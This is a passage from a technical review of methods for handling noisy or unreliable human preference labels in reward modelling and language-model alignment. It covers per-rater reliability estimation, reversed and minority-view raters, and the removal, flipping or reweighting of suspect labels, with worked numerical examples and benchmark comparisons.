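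1. Compute the expected value of the hidden variable for every comparison, $\kappa_i=\dfrac{\tanh(b_jd_i/2)}{2\,b_jd_i}$, or $\tfrac14$ if $b_jd_i=0$.
2. Update each rater's coefficient from that rater's own comparisons: $b_j=\dfrac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2}$.
3. Find the rewards that maximise $\sum_i\big(\tfrac12 b_jd_i-\tfrac12\kappa_i b_j^2d_i^2\big)$ over all comparisons, which requires only solving a set of linear equations. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
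4. Shift the rewards so that they average zero, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust the coefficients to match. Then return to step 1.

If a rater compared 100 pairs whose scores differ by 1 and chose the better item 70 times, the sum of the $d_i$ is $70-30=40$. Starting from $b=1$, every $\kappa_i$ is 0.231 and the new coefficient is $40/46.2=0.866$. With the rewards held fixed, the next round gives 0.849, and the coefficient converges to $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.847$. For a rater who chose the better item 30 times, it would converge to −0.847, and step 3 would then move the rewards in the opposite direction from that rater's choices.

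Each round raises the likelihood, and the algorithm converges to a point where the likelihood is flat, which may not be the true answer. Shejole and colleagues also prove that every local optimum of steps 2 and 3 lies within a bounded distance of the best one. The theorem assumes that the software draws raters and items uniformly at random, and that the number of comparisons is at least proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. It also limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, a range in which even a perfect rater chooses the better item at most 55 per cent of the time. Real data are far from meeting these conditions. The larger of the two test datasets has 37 million combinations of rater and item but only 250,249 comparisons.

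Both datasets record which crowd worker made each comparison. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0 per cent of pairs correctly, and BoRaEM ordered 79.2 per cent correctly. In the other dataset, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, and accuracy was 68.0 per cent for Bradley–Terry, 69.6 per cent for BoRaEM and 70.0 per cent for Crowd-BT. The gain on FaceAge was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed obvious comparisons.

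Reliability estimates mattered much more when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some reversed the correct answer. BoRaEM still performed well when spammers made up as much as 44 per cent of the raters, while plain Bradley–Terry scores became much worse. The rationality model of Jin and colleagues, fitted by gradient descent, did about as well as BoRaEM throughout, so the main benefit of the EM algorithm is speed. BoRaEM took 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for gradient descent and 138 for Crowd-BT.

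### Reliability in language model training

A list of item scores is of little use for language models, because most responses appear in only one pair. RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, therefore combines the language model's own implicit rewards with Crowd-BT's account of raters. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards give to the recorded label. The expectation step computes the probability that this label is correct:

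$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,q_j}{p_i\,q_j+(1-p_i)(1-q_j)}.$$

The maximization step updates the policy and the raters separately. The policy takes a gradient step on

$$-\sum_i\big[w_i\log p_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

and each rater's reliability becomes the average of $w_i$ over that rater's labels. In practice, RE-PO processes small batches and moves $q_j$ only part of the way, by default a tenth, towards the average in the current batch.

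For a rater with $q_j=0.8$, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 90 per cent gets $w=0.97$, and one to which it assigns 10 per cent gets $w=0.31$. The gradient weight is $w_i-p_i$, which is positive whenever $q_j$ exceeds one half, so even a very suspicious label still moves the model towards its recorded winner, though very weakly. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that the loss reverses the direction of training for such a label. RE-PO uses the same gradient as the known-rate likelihood but estimates the error rate during training.

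RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that one of the labels was correct. The task was to give a category number and nothing else. The preferred response gave the right number, followed by a series of further, made-up questions and answers. The rejected response gave the right number and a one-line explanation.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring $q_j$ to the rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the expected log-likelihood, as a function of $q_j$ alone, having a single peak at the true value. It assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. The estimates can fail when the probabilities don't match. If the model has learned nothing and every $p_i$ is one half, the formula for $w_i$ gives $w_i=q_j$, so the estimate stays at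 its starting value. If the model has memorised every label, each $w_i$ is close to 1 and every rater looks perfect. When the researchers flipped known shares of the labels for one or two artificial raters and trained a small Qwen model, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones.

The main experiments had no rater identities, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one virtual rater. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5 per cent with DPO to 35.5 per cent with RE-PO. Much of this gain depended on the starting reliability and how quickly it was updated. Changing either setting while keeping the other at its default gave win rates between 30.1 and 33.4 per cent.

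Another large gain may come from a change in the loss function rather than from correcting errors. RE-PO raised the unadjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B trained with IPO from 41.6 to 48.6 per cent. To apply RE-PO to other losses, Cao and colleagues turn the difference between the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse into a probability. For IPO's squared loss, that difference is proportional to the margin, so the RE-PO version trains with a logistic loss.

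A further test estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters in MultiPref. Compared with plain DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for Llama. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label. Training on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all raters would show that. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. The main group moved nearer to 1 when the starting value was higher, so the estimates are safer to read as a ranking of raters than as accuracy rates.

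Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose RGPO, which estimates rater reliability before training the policy. It needs several labels on each pair. Following Dawid and Skene, it gives every rater a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true answer (A, B or tie) and recorded answer. EM then alternates between inferring the true answers and recomputing the tables. A rater's score is the average probability of recording the true answer. RGPO drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree. With the default scaling, a pair on which the weighted vote is evenly split still keeps 57 per cent of the weight of a unanimous one.

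Training Llama 3 on MultiPref with RGPO instead of DPO raised its length-adjusted win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent, and its score on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7 to 46.6. Using the reliability estimates without the agreement weights produced more than half of each gain. The estimates also increased the share of pairs classified as ties from 12 to 29 per cent, so some of the benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. Dropping the pairs on which raters reported low confidence raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2. Comparing RGPO with a majority vote that discarded as many pairs would better test what the reliability estimates add.

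Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores probably reflect poor estimates more than poor raters. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of labels as one rater, although a position may contain labels from several people.

### Raters who choose the wrong way round

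Someone who misreads the instructions and marks the worse response every time provides as much information as a perfect rater, provided the developer notices. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make use of such labels. Their method, TriTrust, trains a reward network together with a rationality coefficient for each rater, which they call trust. If $\Delta$ is the learned reward difference between two clips of behaviour, and $y$ is 1 when the rater prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss with respect to trust is

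$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b_j}=\sum\big[\sigma(b_j\Delta)-y\big]\,\Delta.$$

The parameter $b_j$ rises when rater $j$'s labels agree with the learned reward and falls when they contradict it. Random labels pull it towards zero on average. When $b_j$ is negative, a vote for one clip counts in the likelihood as evidence for the other.

There is a catch, because for every rater and every pair,

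$$\sigma\big(b_j\,(r_1-r_2)\big)=\sigma\big((-b_j)\,((-r_1)-(-r_2))\big).$$

Negating all the rewards and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged. A model with three reliable raters and one reversed rater therefore has the same likelihood as a model with one reliable rater, three reversed raters and the opposite reward. Collecting more preference labels can't show which model is right, and a policy trained on the wrong reward would seek out the worst behaviour. Crowd-BT has the same problem, since negating the rewards and replacing each $q_j$ with $1-q_j$ also leaves every probability unchanged.

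Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine everything in the model except the direction and scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them. The proof requires that the comparisons link all the clips and that raters overlap on some pairs with unequal rewards. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the scale, and the constant doesn't affect any comparison.

TriTrust chooses a direction by assuming that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the majority determines which way the rewards first move. Trust then rises for raters who agree with that direction and falls for those who don't. In simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, starting from zero found the right direction in all 200 runs. Starting from large random rewards found it in only 36 per cent, because the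 first trust updates favoured whichever raters happened to agree with the random values. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, starting from zero led to the wrong direction every time. Each simulated rater gave the same number of labels. In a real project, the number of labels would matter more than the number of raters, since one reversed rater who supplied most of the data could set the direction alone.

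A few gold labels can replace the assumption about the majority. If the learned reward orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly, its negation orders 20 per cent correctly. With eleven gold pairs, choosing whichever version orders more of them correctly would pick the right one about 99 per cent of the time. A good starting point can also lead to the right version. RE-PO starts from a language model with reasonable preferences and from reliabilities of at least one half, which effectively assumes that most labels are right.

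Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on simulated robot control with three reliable raters and one reversed rater. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, the robot trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent when training used the true reward. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust's rate, and trusting all raters equally almost never led to success. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with a reversed one raised TriTrust's average return from 263 to 533, because TriTrust could recover information from the reversed labels and the random ones contained none.

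All of these raters were simulated, with coefficients of exactly 1, 0 or −1. Consistently reversed raters may be rare in practice, and a negative estimate based on a few labels could easily be chance. If it is, inverting that rater's labels would do more harm than ignoring them. When a rater reversed answers only some of the time, TriTrust's trust estimate settled near zero or slightly above it, so the method gave those labels little weight instead of inverting them.

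### Skill that varies by subject

A single accuracy figure per rater is too crude when raters know different subjects, as the simulated specialists of Daniels-Koch and Freedman do. Suppose a cook is right about 95 per cent of cooking questions and 60 per cent of medical ones, and a nurse is right about 60 per cent of cooking questions and 95 per cent of medical ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, each has an overall accuracy of 77.5 per cent, so when they disagree about a recipe, their answers get equal weight. If accuracy is estimated separately for each subject, the cook's answer has a 0.93 probability of being right.

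Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, let the rationality coefficient depend on the context and learn it together with a neural reward. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the main version rules out reversed raters by keeping coefficients at zero or above, and it uses trusted validation labels to choose which version of the model to keep. Letting the coefficient vary by context requires more data. A rater with 60 labels across six subjects averages only ten per subject, so each subject's estimate also needs to shrink towards that rater's overall average.

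Such estimates are easiest to check against people's real accuracy on questions with known answers. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models on class labels and questions with fixed answer options. It treats each label from rater $j$ as coming from the model's own prediction with probability $\beta_j$ and from a random guess otherwise. With two options, this is Crowd-BT with $q_j=(1+\beta_j)/2$, so the results are relevant to preference pairs, although none of the experiments used them.

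The simulated raters gave the right answer 90, 50 or 10 per cent of the time. REALM always ranked them in the right order without seeing a gold label. With three to five answer options, its estimates of $\beta_j$ for the best raters ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. With two options they were only 0.28 to 0.44, although the correct value for a rater with 90 per cent accuracy is 0.8. Two options make it harder to tell an unreliable rater from an uncertain model, because even a guess is right half the time. Preference data have the same weakness, so it is easier to rank raters than to estimate each one's error rate accurately.

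One of the two-option tests also shows how much the starting model matters. Two of the three raters were right only 10 per cent of the time, so they were reversing the answers rather than guessing. Ordinary training of the largest model led to 26.3 per cent accuracy, well below chance, while REALM reached 76.5 per cent, close to the 77.8 per cent from training on correct labels. A model that reversed every answer would have fitted most of the labels better, so the data alone did not favour the correct answers. The language model probably already knew enough everyday physics to start training closer to the correct answers than to the reversed ones.

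REALM also did well with labels from real crowd workers, who marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. With one label per comment, it raised a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent. With all the labels, it reached 93.5 per cent, compared with 91.6 for a model trained on Dawid and Skene's inferred answers and 84.9 for one trained on majority votes. A typical project should expect smaller gains, because Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar skill, REALM made almost no difference.

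They also extended the method to raters whose skill varies by task, estimating each rater's reliability separately for each task. When only one of three simulated raters was reliable on each task, accuracy for the largest model rose by 6 to 12 points. The researchers gave the model a task label for each question. Ordinary chatbot prompts have no such labels, so a developer would first have to sort them into subjects.

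### Raters with minority values

All these methods measure reliability as agreement with a shared preference, so a careful rater with unusual values can look careless. Suppose 80 raters want blunt feedback on stories and 20 want encouragement. Factual questions make up 70 per cent of the data, and everyone answers them correctly 90 per cent of the time. The rest are questions of tone, on which each rater follows their own view 90 per cent of the time. If the learned reward is right on the factual questions and follows the majority on tone, it agrees with the minority raters on $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66$ per cent of pairs and with the others on 90 per cent.

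Weighting votes by log-odds as before gives a minority rater a weight of 0.66 and a majority rater 2.20. The minority, a fifth of the raters, then has only 7 per cent of the voting weight, so their sound judgements on factual questions lose influence too. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would restore their weight on facts but worsen the problem with tone. The minority matches the reward on tone only 10 per cent of the time, so a method that allows negative weights would count their votes for encouragement as votes for bluntness. A bias shared by the majority has a similar effect, since the few raters who avoid it look unreliable.

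RGPO trains the policy towards the inferred preference on every pair it keeps, so the minority's view loses influence even if that preference is only a summary. Huang and colleagues say that it is not meant to impose a single correct answer.

Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge research that treats disagreement on subjective tasks as something to preserve, and say that REALM targets only differences in reliability relative to a gold reference. This is reasonable for questions with a correct answer, but a typical preference dataset mixes them with matters of taste, so someone has to separate the two.

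A developer could also give up the single shared reward. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward components on crowdsourced comparisons of robot behaviour and combines them with weights that depend on the clip. This achieved the best average result in each of three groups of tasks. However, the weights do not depend on the rater, so two people who disagree about the same pair still contribute to one score. The method can learn that smoothness matters in one situation and speed in another, but not that raters differ in which they value. Learning that would require separate rewards for individual raters or groups, and the developer would have to decide whose reward the policy should follow.

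If a project keeps a single reward model, it is safest to estimate reliability only on questions that evidence can settle, and to give every rater who does well on those an equal vote on the rest. In the example, all 100 raters would have the same weight. Showing a rater the same pair more than once can help distinguish a sincere minority view from random clicking.

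## Removing, flipping or down-weighting suspect labels

A developer can look for individual labels that seem wrong, then remove them, flip them or give them less weight. This can catch a careful rater's misclicks, whereas a reliability score gives every label from one rater the same weight. It also does not require knowing who gave each label, which many datasets do not record.

Four kinds of evidence commonly make a label suspect:

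- Several reward models trained on the dataset itself give the recorded winner a small or negative margin on average.
- Most of a committee of outside reward models, trained on other data, score the recorded loser higher.
- A language model acting as a judge gives the recorded loser the higher score.
- The responses have an unusual perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. One such test compares each response's perplexity with and without the prompt.

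The first three predict which response is better. Perplexity is a weaker clue because it mainly indicates how much a model could still learn from the text.

### What each treatment does to the error rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 200 have wrong labels. A detector flags 120 of the wrong labels and 80 correct ones. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 80 wrong labels among 800, an error rate of 10 per cent. Flipping them corrects 120 labels but makes 80 correct ones wrong, which leaves 160 wrong among 1,000, or 16 per cent.

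In general, let $W$ of $N$ labels be wrong, and let the detector flag $F$ labels, of which a share $p$ are wrong. Flipping changes the number of wrong labels to

$$W-pF+(1-p)F=W+(1-2p)F,$$

which is less than $W$ only if $p>\tfrac12$. Flipping therefore helps only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removal has an easier test to pass. It lowers the error rate whenever $p>W/N$, that is, whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than labels in general. Flipping gives a lower error rate than removal only if the flipped labels end up cleaner than the unflagged ones. In the example, that would require more than 90 per cent of the flagged labels to be wrong.

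The same detector can pass or fail these tests depending on the dataset. The one above catches 60 per cent of wrong labels and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of correct ones:

| Labels wrong at the start | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Error rate after removal | Error rate after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 40% | 80% | 22.9% | 22.0% |

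In a fairly clean dataset, most flags are false alarms, and flipping more than doubles the error rate.

Removal also discards data, but little information in the 20 per cent example. By the earlier $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for near-ties, the 1,000 original labels are worth 360 clean ones. Flipping the flagged labels raises this to 462, and removing them, which leaves 800 labels, raises it to 512. Keeping them at half weight gives 452, because 60 per cent of them are wrong. Down-weighting beats removal only when most of the flagged labels are right, as in a group where 40 per cent are wrong.

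### Margins from an ensemble

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, presenting the same data in a different order each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins (the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other). The average was negative for about 25 per cent of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

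The averages varied widely. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that supplied one, while two nearly identical questions about a user's running plans differed by 0.003.

To check the averages, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and sorted its pairs by margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4 per cent of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4 per cent in the group near zero and 95.6 per cent in the highest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels in the lowest group would cut its error rate from 84 to 16 per cent, but flipping those near zero would slightly increase the errors there.

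The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made them useful. This is weaker evidence of mistakes than it seems, because if careful raters split 80–20 on every pair, a model trained on the minority fifth of the labels would also learn the preferences in reverse, even though no rater had made an error.

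They also tried softer treatments. One replaced suspect labels with smoothed ones. Another, the adaptive margin, used the average margin $\hat\mu$ as a target in the loss. Such a loss is usually $-\log\sigma(m-\hat\mu)$, but the paper prints $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. In the usual form, a label's initial gradient weight is $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. For a pair with an average margin of −5.86, that weight is 0.003, so the label has almost no effect at first.

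Reward models trained in the ordinary way or with only the adaptive margin were the most accurate on the original validation labels, but their accuracy fluctuated on the labels GPT-4 had checked. Reward models trained with flipping or smoothing were steadier on both sets of labels. PPO without a KL penalty was also more stable with these models. GPT-4-turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on 100 ordinary requests for help.

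Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a statistical argument for a related filter in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They show that the training loss estimates the expected loss more accurately when reward differences are large and consistent. Filtering by these differences improved reward models and policies in their tests. However, Gao and colleagues' gold-margin experiments showed that a filter based only on the size of the difference can't find random flips.

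### Filtering while the model learns

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels throughout training. At each update, it computes the loss of every recorded label under the current reward model. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold, flips those whose loss is above an upper threshold, and leaves the rest out of that update. The upper threshold is $3\ln 10\approx 6.9$, so RIME flips a label only if the model gives it a probability below 0.1 per cent.

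The lower threshold comes from a short calculation. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A flipped label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If correct labels have losses below $\rho=0.1$, flipped labels have losses above 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. But a correct label on an exact tie has a loss of 0.69, and raising $\rho$ to 0.69 to include it lowers the bound for flipped labels to 0.69, so the gap disappears. RIME therefore adds a tolerance based on how much the losses vary, and reduces it as training proceeds.

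Early filtering mistakes can reinforce themselves, so RIME also warm-starts the reward model. Before any labels arrive, the model learns to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the unfiltered algorithm it builds on, on six simulated robot tasks with randomly flipped labels. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30 per cent, the success rate was 86 per cent with RIME and 50 per cent with PEBBLE for pressing a button, 52 and 19 per cent for sweeping an object into a hole, and 42 and 26 per cent for hammering. RIME also had higher returns on two walking tasks, but not on a running task, where it scored 602 and PEBBLE 605. Results varied widely between runs.

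With 30 per cent of labels reversed on the button task, the full method succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The success rate was 65 per cent without the warm start, 51 per cent without flipping suspect labels and 35 per cent without the lower threshold. Flipping helped here, probably because the errors were true reversals and the threshold for flipping was strict.

In a small test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips. If the errors had been equally likely on every pair, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four correct ones. The errors therefore probably fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, or reflected a different idea of a good backflip.

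### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*. It covers 13 methods, most of which pair a way of finding suspect labels with either removal or flipping:

- GPT-4o as a judge, with removal or flipping.
- The average margin of eight models trained on the dataset, with removal or flipping.
- A committee of six public reward models, with removal or flipping. The committee flags a label either by majority or only when all six vote against it.
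- Three filters based on perplexity, two that remove pairs and one that flips them.
- Two filters that keep about 6,000 prompts for their complexity or diversity, without looking at the labels.

Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it further with DPO. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, removal | Majority vote, flipping | Unanimous vote, removal | Unanimous vote, flipping |
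|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 | 5.37 |

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods to raise the average reward on all four datasets. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses at least as good as those from uncleaned data on 65 to 77 per cent of 200 prompts. Ties count as successes in this measure, so two identical models would score above 50 per cent.

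Cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of 52 cases across all methods and datasets: 5 of 13 on Anthropic-HH, 10 of 13 on UltraFeedback, 7 of 13 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 8 of 13 on HelpSteer2. Flipping raised the reward in only 3 of 20 cases, and removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons that used the same detector. Flipping raised the reward on Anthropic-HH with both kinds of committee vote. Other estimates suggest that many labels in that dataset are wrong, which fits the earlier calculation that flipping helps only when the error rate is high.

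On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority vote flagged raised the reward by a third, but removing only the pairs that a unanimous vote flagged nearly halved the reward. This is hard to explain by label quality, because the unanimously flagged pairs are a subset of the majority-flagged ones and should be the clearest errors. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much of this is chance.

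Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions or requests to describe products without any data about them. Flipping the label can't repair such pairs, and some of their labels were correct. Majority removal therefore partly works by filtering out poor prompts. The filter for complex prompts supports this reading, since it raised the reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.00 to 6.72 without checking any labels.

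The reported scores favour methods such as margins and perplexity, which require the developer to choose what share of pairs to treat, because Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and reported the share that performed best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs with the smallest margins gave rewards of 6.00, 6.48, 5.88 and 5.87 at those shares. Only the 20 per cent share beat the uncleaned score of 6.32, so a developer who chose one of the four in advance would probably have made the model worse.

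The benefit of majority removal also depended on the dataset. Across four other base models, it always raised the reward on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. When a second reward model was used for scoring, no cleaning method beat training on the uncleaned UltraFeedback data. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so their errors may differ from those of human raters. With seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, majority removal helped in 26 of 28 cases.

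One of those algorithms was robust DPO, whose loss is designed for randomly flipped labels. Without cleaning, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and majority removal improved its score on each of them.

Cleaning existing labels takes little money or time compared with collecting new ones. For the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, the GPT-4o judge cost about $350, and the committee took less than six hours on four H200 processors. Training and applying the eight reward models took up to 16 hours. The benchmark evaluates only the trained policy. Without gold labels, Yeh and Li could not count how many errors each detector found or how many correct labels it flagged.

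### Learning the weights

Instead of setting a cut-off, a developer can learn how much weight each label should have. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that the right weights can, under idealised conditions, undo the effect of flips completely. If labels for the first response have weight $g^+$, labels for the second have weight $g^-$, and a share $\tilde p$ of labels favour the first, the learned margin is

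$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

In the earlier example, where flipped labels shrank a margin from 2.20 to 1.05, weighting labels that favor the better response 3.2 times as heavily as the others restores the full margin. It is hard to find these weights without knowing which response is better.

DORM, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, uses a separate validation set as its guide. It trains a reward model on ratings, with binary preferences converted to the same scale. Each example gets an initial weight

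$$w^0=\exp(u-\gamma q),$$

where $u$ is the model's uncertainty, $q$ is the gap between its prediction and the label, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. To measure $u$, the method repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and takes the variance. An example on which the model is unsure keeps a high weight because it may be informative. A label that contradicts a confident prediction gets a low weight because it may be wrong.

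On HelpSteer2, hard examples averaged $u=0.23$ and $q=0.34$, while examples with artificial noise averaged $u=0.14$ and $q=0.62$. With $\gamma=1$, those averages give weights of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the noisy ones, so the initial rule separates the two groups only modestly.

A second stage adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)+\beta\sum_i(w_i-w_i^0)^2,$$

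where $\theta^*(w)$ is the model that results from training with weights $w$. In other words, data gain weight if training on them lowers the validation loss, and the penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every change in the weights, so DORM updates the weights and the model together. Each pass through the data takes 3.5 hours instead of 2.4.

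A 12-billion-parameter DORM model scored 90.5 per cent on RewardBench with 50,000 training examples and 5,000 for validation. One rival scored 90.4 with more than ten times as much data, but another scored 89.9 with only 20,000 examples. In a slightly smaller version of the experiment, ordinary training scored 85.3, using only DORM's initial weights scored 86.4, using only its second stage scored 89.1, and using both scored 90.2. Policies trained with DORM's reward model beat those trained with the ordinary one 61.2 per cent of the time.

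DORM learned one weight for each of its five source datasets, rather than one for each label, to save computing time. These weights can't separate a wrong label from a correct one in the same dataset. DORM beat ordinary training by 2.7 points with no labels flipped, and its lead grew to only 3.6 points when the researchers randomly flipped 10,000 of the 50,000 labels.

The weights also show how a learned filter can mistake corrective data for noise. The weight of OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter common biases in models that judge responses, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The DORM paper interprets this drop as a sign of noise, but examples that correct a common bias will disagree with data that contain it.

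### Choosing labels during training

The simplest filter keeps the labels that the model already fits well, which tends to reinforce its mistakes. To reduce this problem, collaborative reward modeling (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025, *Two Minds Better Than One*) trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70 or 80 per cent of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those pairs. Every pass through the data starts with large-margin pairs and moves on to harder ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

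With 40 per cent of HH-RLHF's training labels flipped, the method scored 74.4 on RewardBench, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training. A single model filtering its own data scored 67.6, so much of the gain came from having a second model select the labels. The lead over ordinary training was slightly larger without added flips, at 77.6 against 66.5, so the method must do more than catch random flips. It may be discarding errors in the original labels or benefiting from training on easier pairs. On HH-RLHF's own test set, the method's lead with 40 per cent of labels flipped was only 1.1 points.

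SelectiveRM, presented at ICML 2026 in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. It works with ratings of single responses. The cost of matching a rated response $(x_i,r_i)$ to the model's prediction $\hat r_j$ for another response is

$$C_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are vectors that represent the texts. The first term is small if the texts are similar, and the second is small if the label fits the prediction. Optimal transport finds the set of matches with the lowest total cost. SelectiveRM uses a partial version that may leave a fixed share of the data unmatched, and the most expensive labels drop out of that training step. For example, if the model gives high scores to nine similar polite refusals, a "bad" label on a tenth has no cheap match. The best share to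 keep is roughly one minus the error rate.

With 20 per cent of labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 rival methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. In safety tests, a Qwen policy trained with SelectiveRM's reward model scored 2 to 5 points higher than one trained with the ordinary reward model. The experiments trained only a small network on top of a frozen reward model that had already learned from preference data, which probably made unusual labels easier to spot.

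SelectiveRM also needs an estimate of the error rate. The estimates came from Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, which flagged 1.4 per cent of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences. The HH-RLHF figure covers 321,600 labels, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the tool apparently assessed each response on its own. That can flag a mediocre response as mislabelled even when it was correctly preferred to a terrible one. Treating 39 per cent as the error rate would therefore discard many correct labels.

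### When the detector shares the error

A detector trained on the same labels it checks learns the raters' biases, and can then flag correct labels that go against those biases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are ordinary, and 90 of those are mislabeled. The other 100 are like the earlier medicine example, and raters chose the fluent answer with the wrong dose in 70 of them. An ensemble trained on these data learns to prefer fluency. It flags 60 of the ordinary errors, but also the 30 correct labels on the medicine pairs.

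Two thirds of the flagged labels are wrong, so both removal and flipping pass the test. Removal lowers the overall error rate from 16 to 11 per cent. But on the medicine pairs, it raises the error rate from 70 to 100 per cent, because only the wrong labels remain. Flipping has the same result there. Both methods therefore have to pass the test on each kind of pair, not just on the dataset as a whole.

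More models help only if they make different mistakes. Averaging ten reward models trained on the same labels in different orders can cancel out chance differences in training, but not a bias in the labels. The two models in collaborative reward modeling also learn from the same labels, so they could share a bias too. A committee of outside models may do better, though its members could have learned the same bias elsewhere. SelectiveRM's developers acknowledge that their method could fail if errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference.

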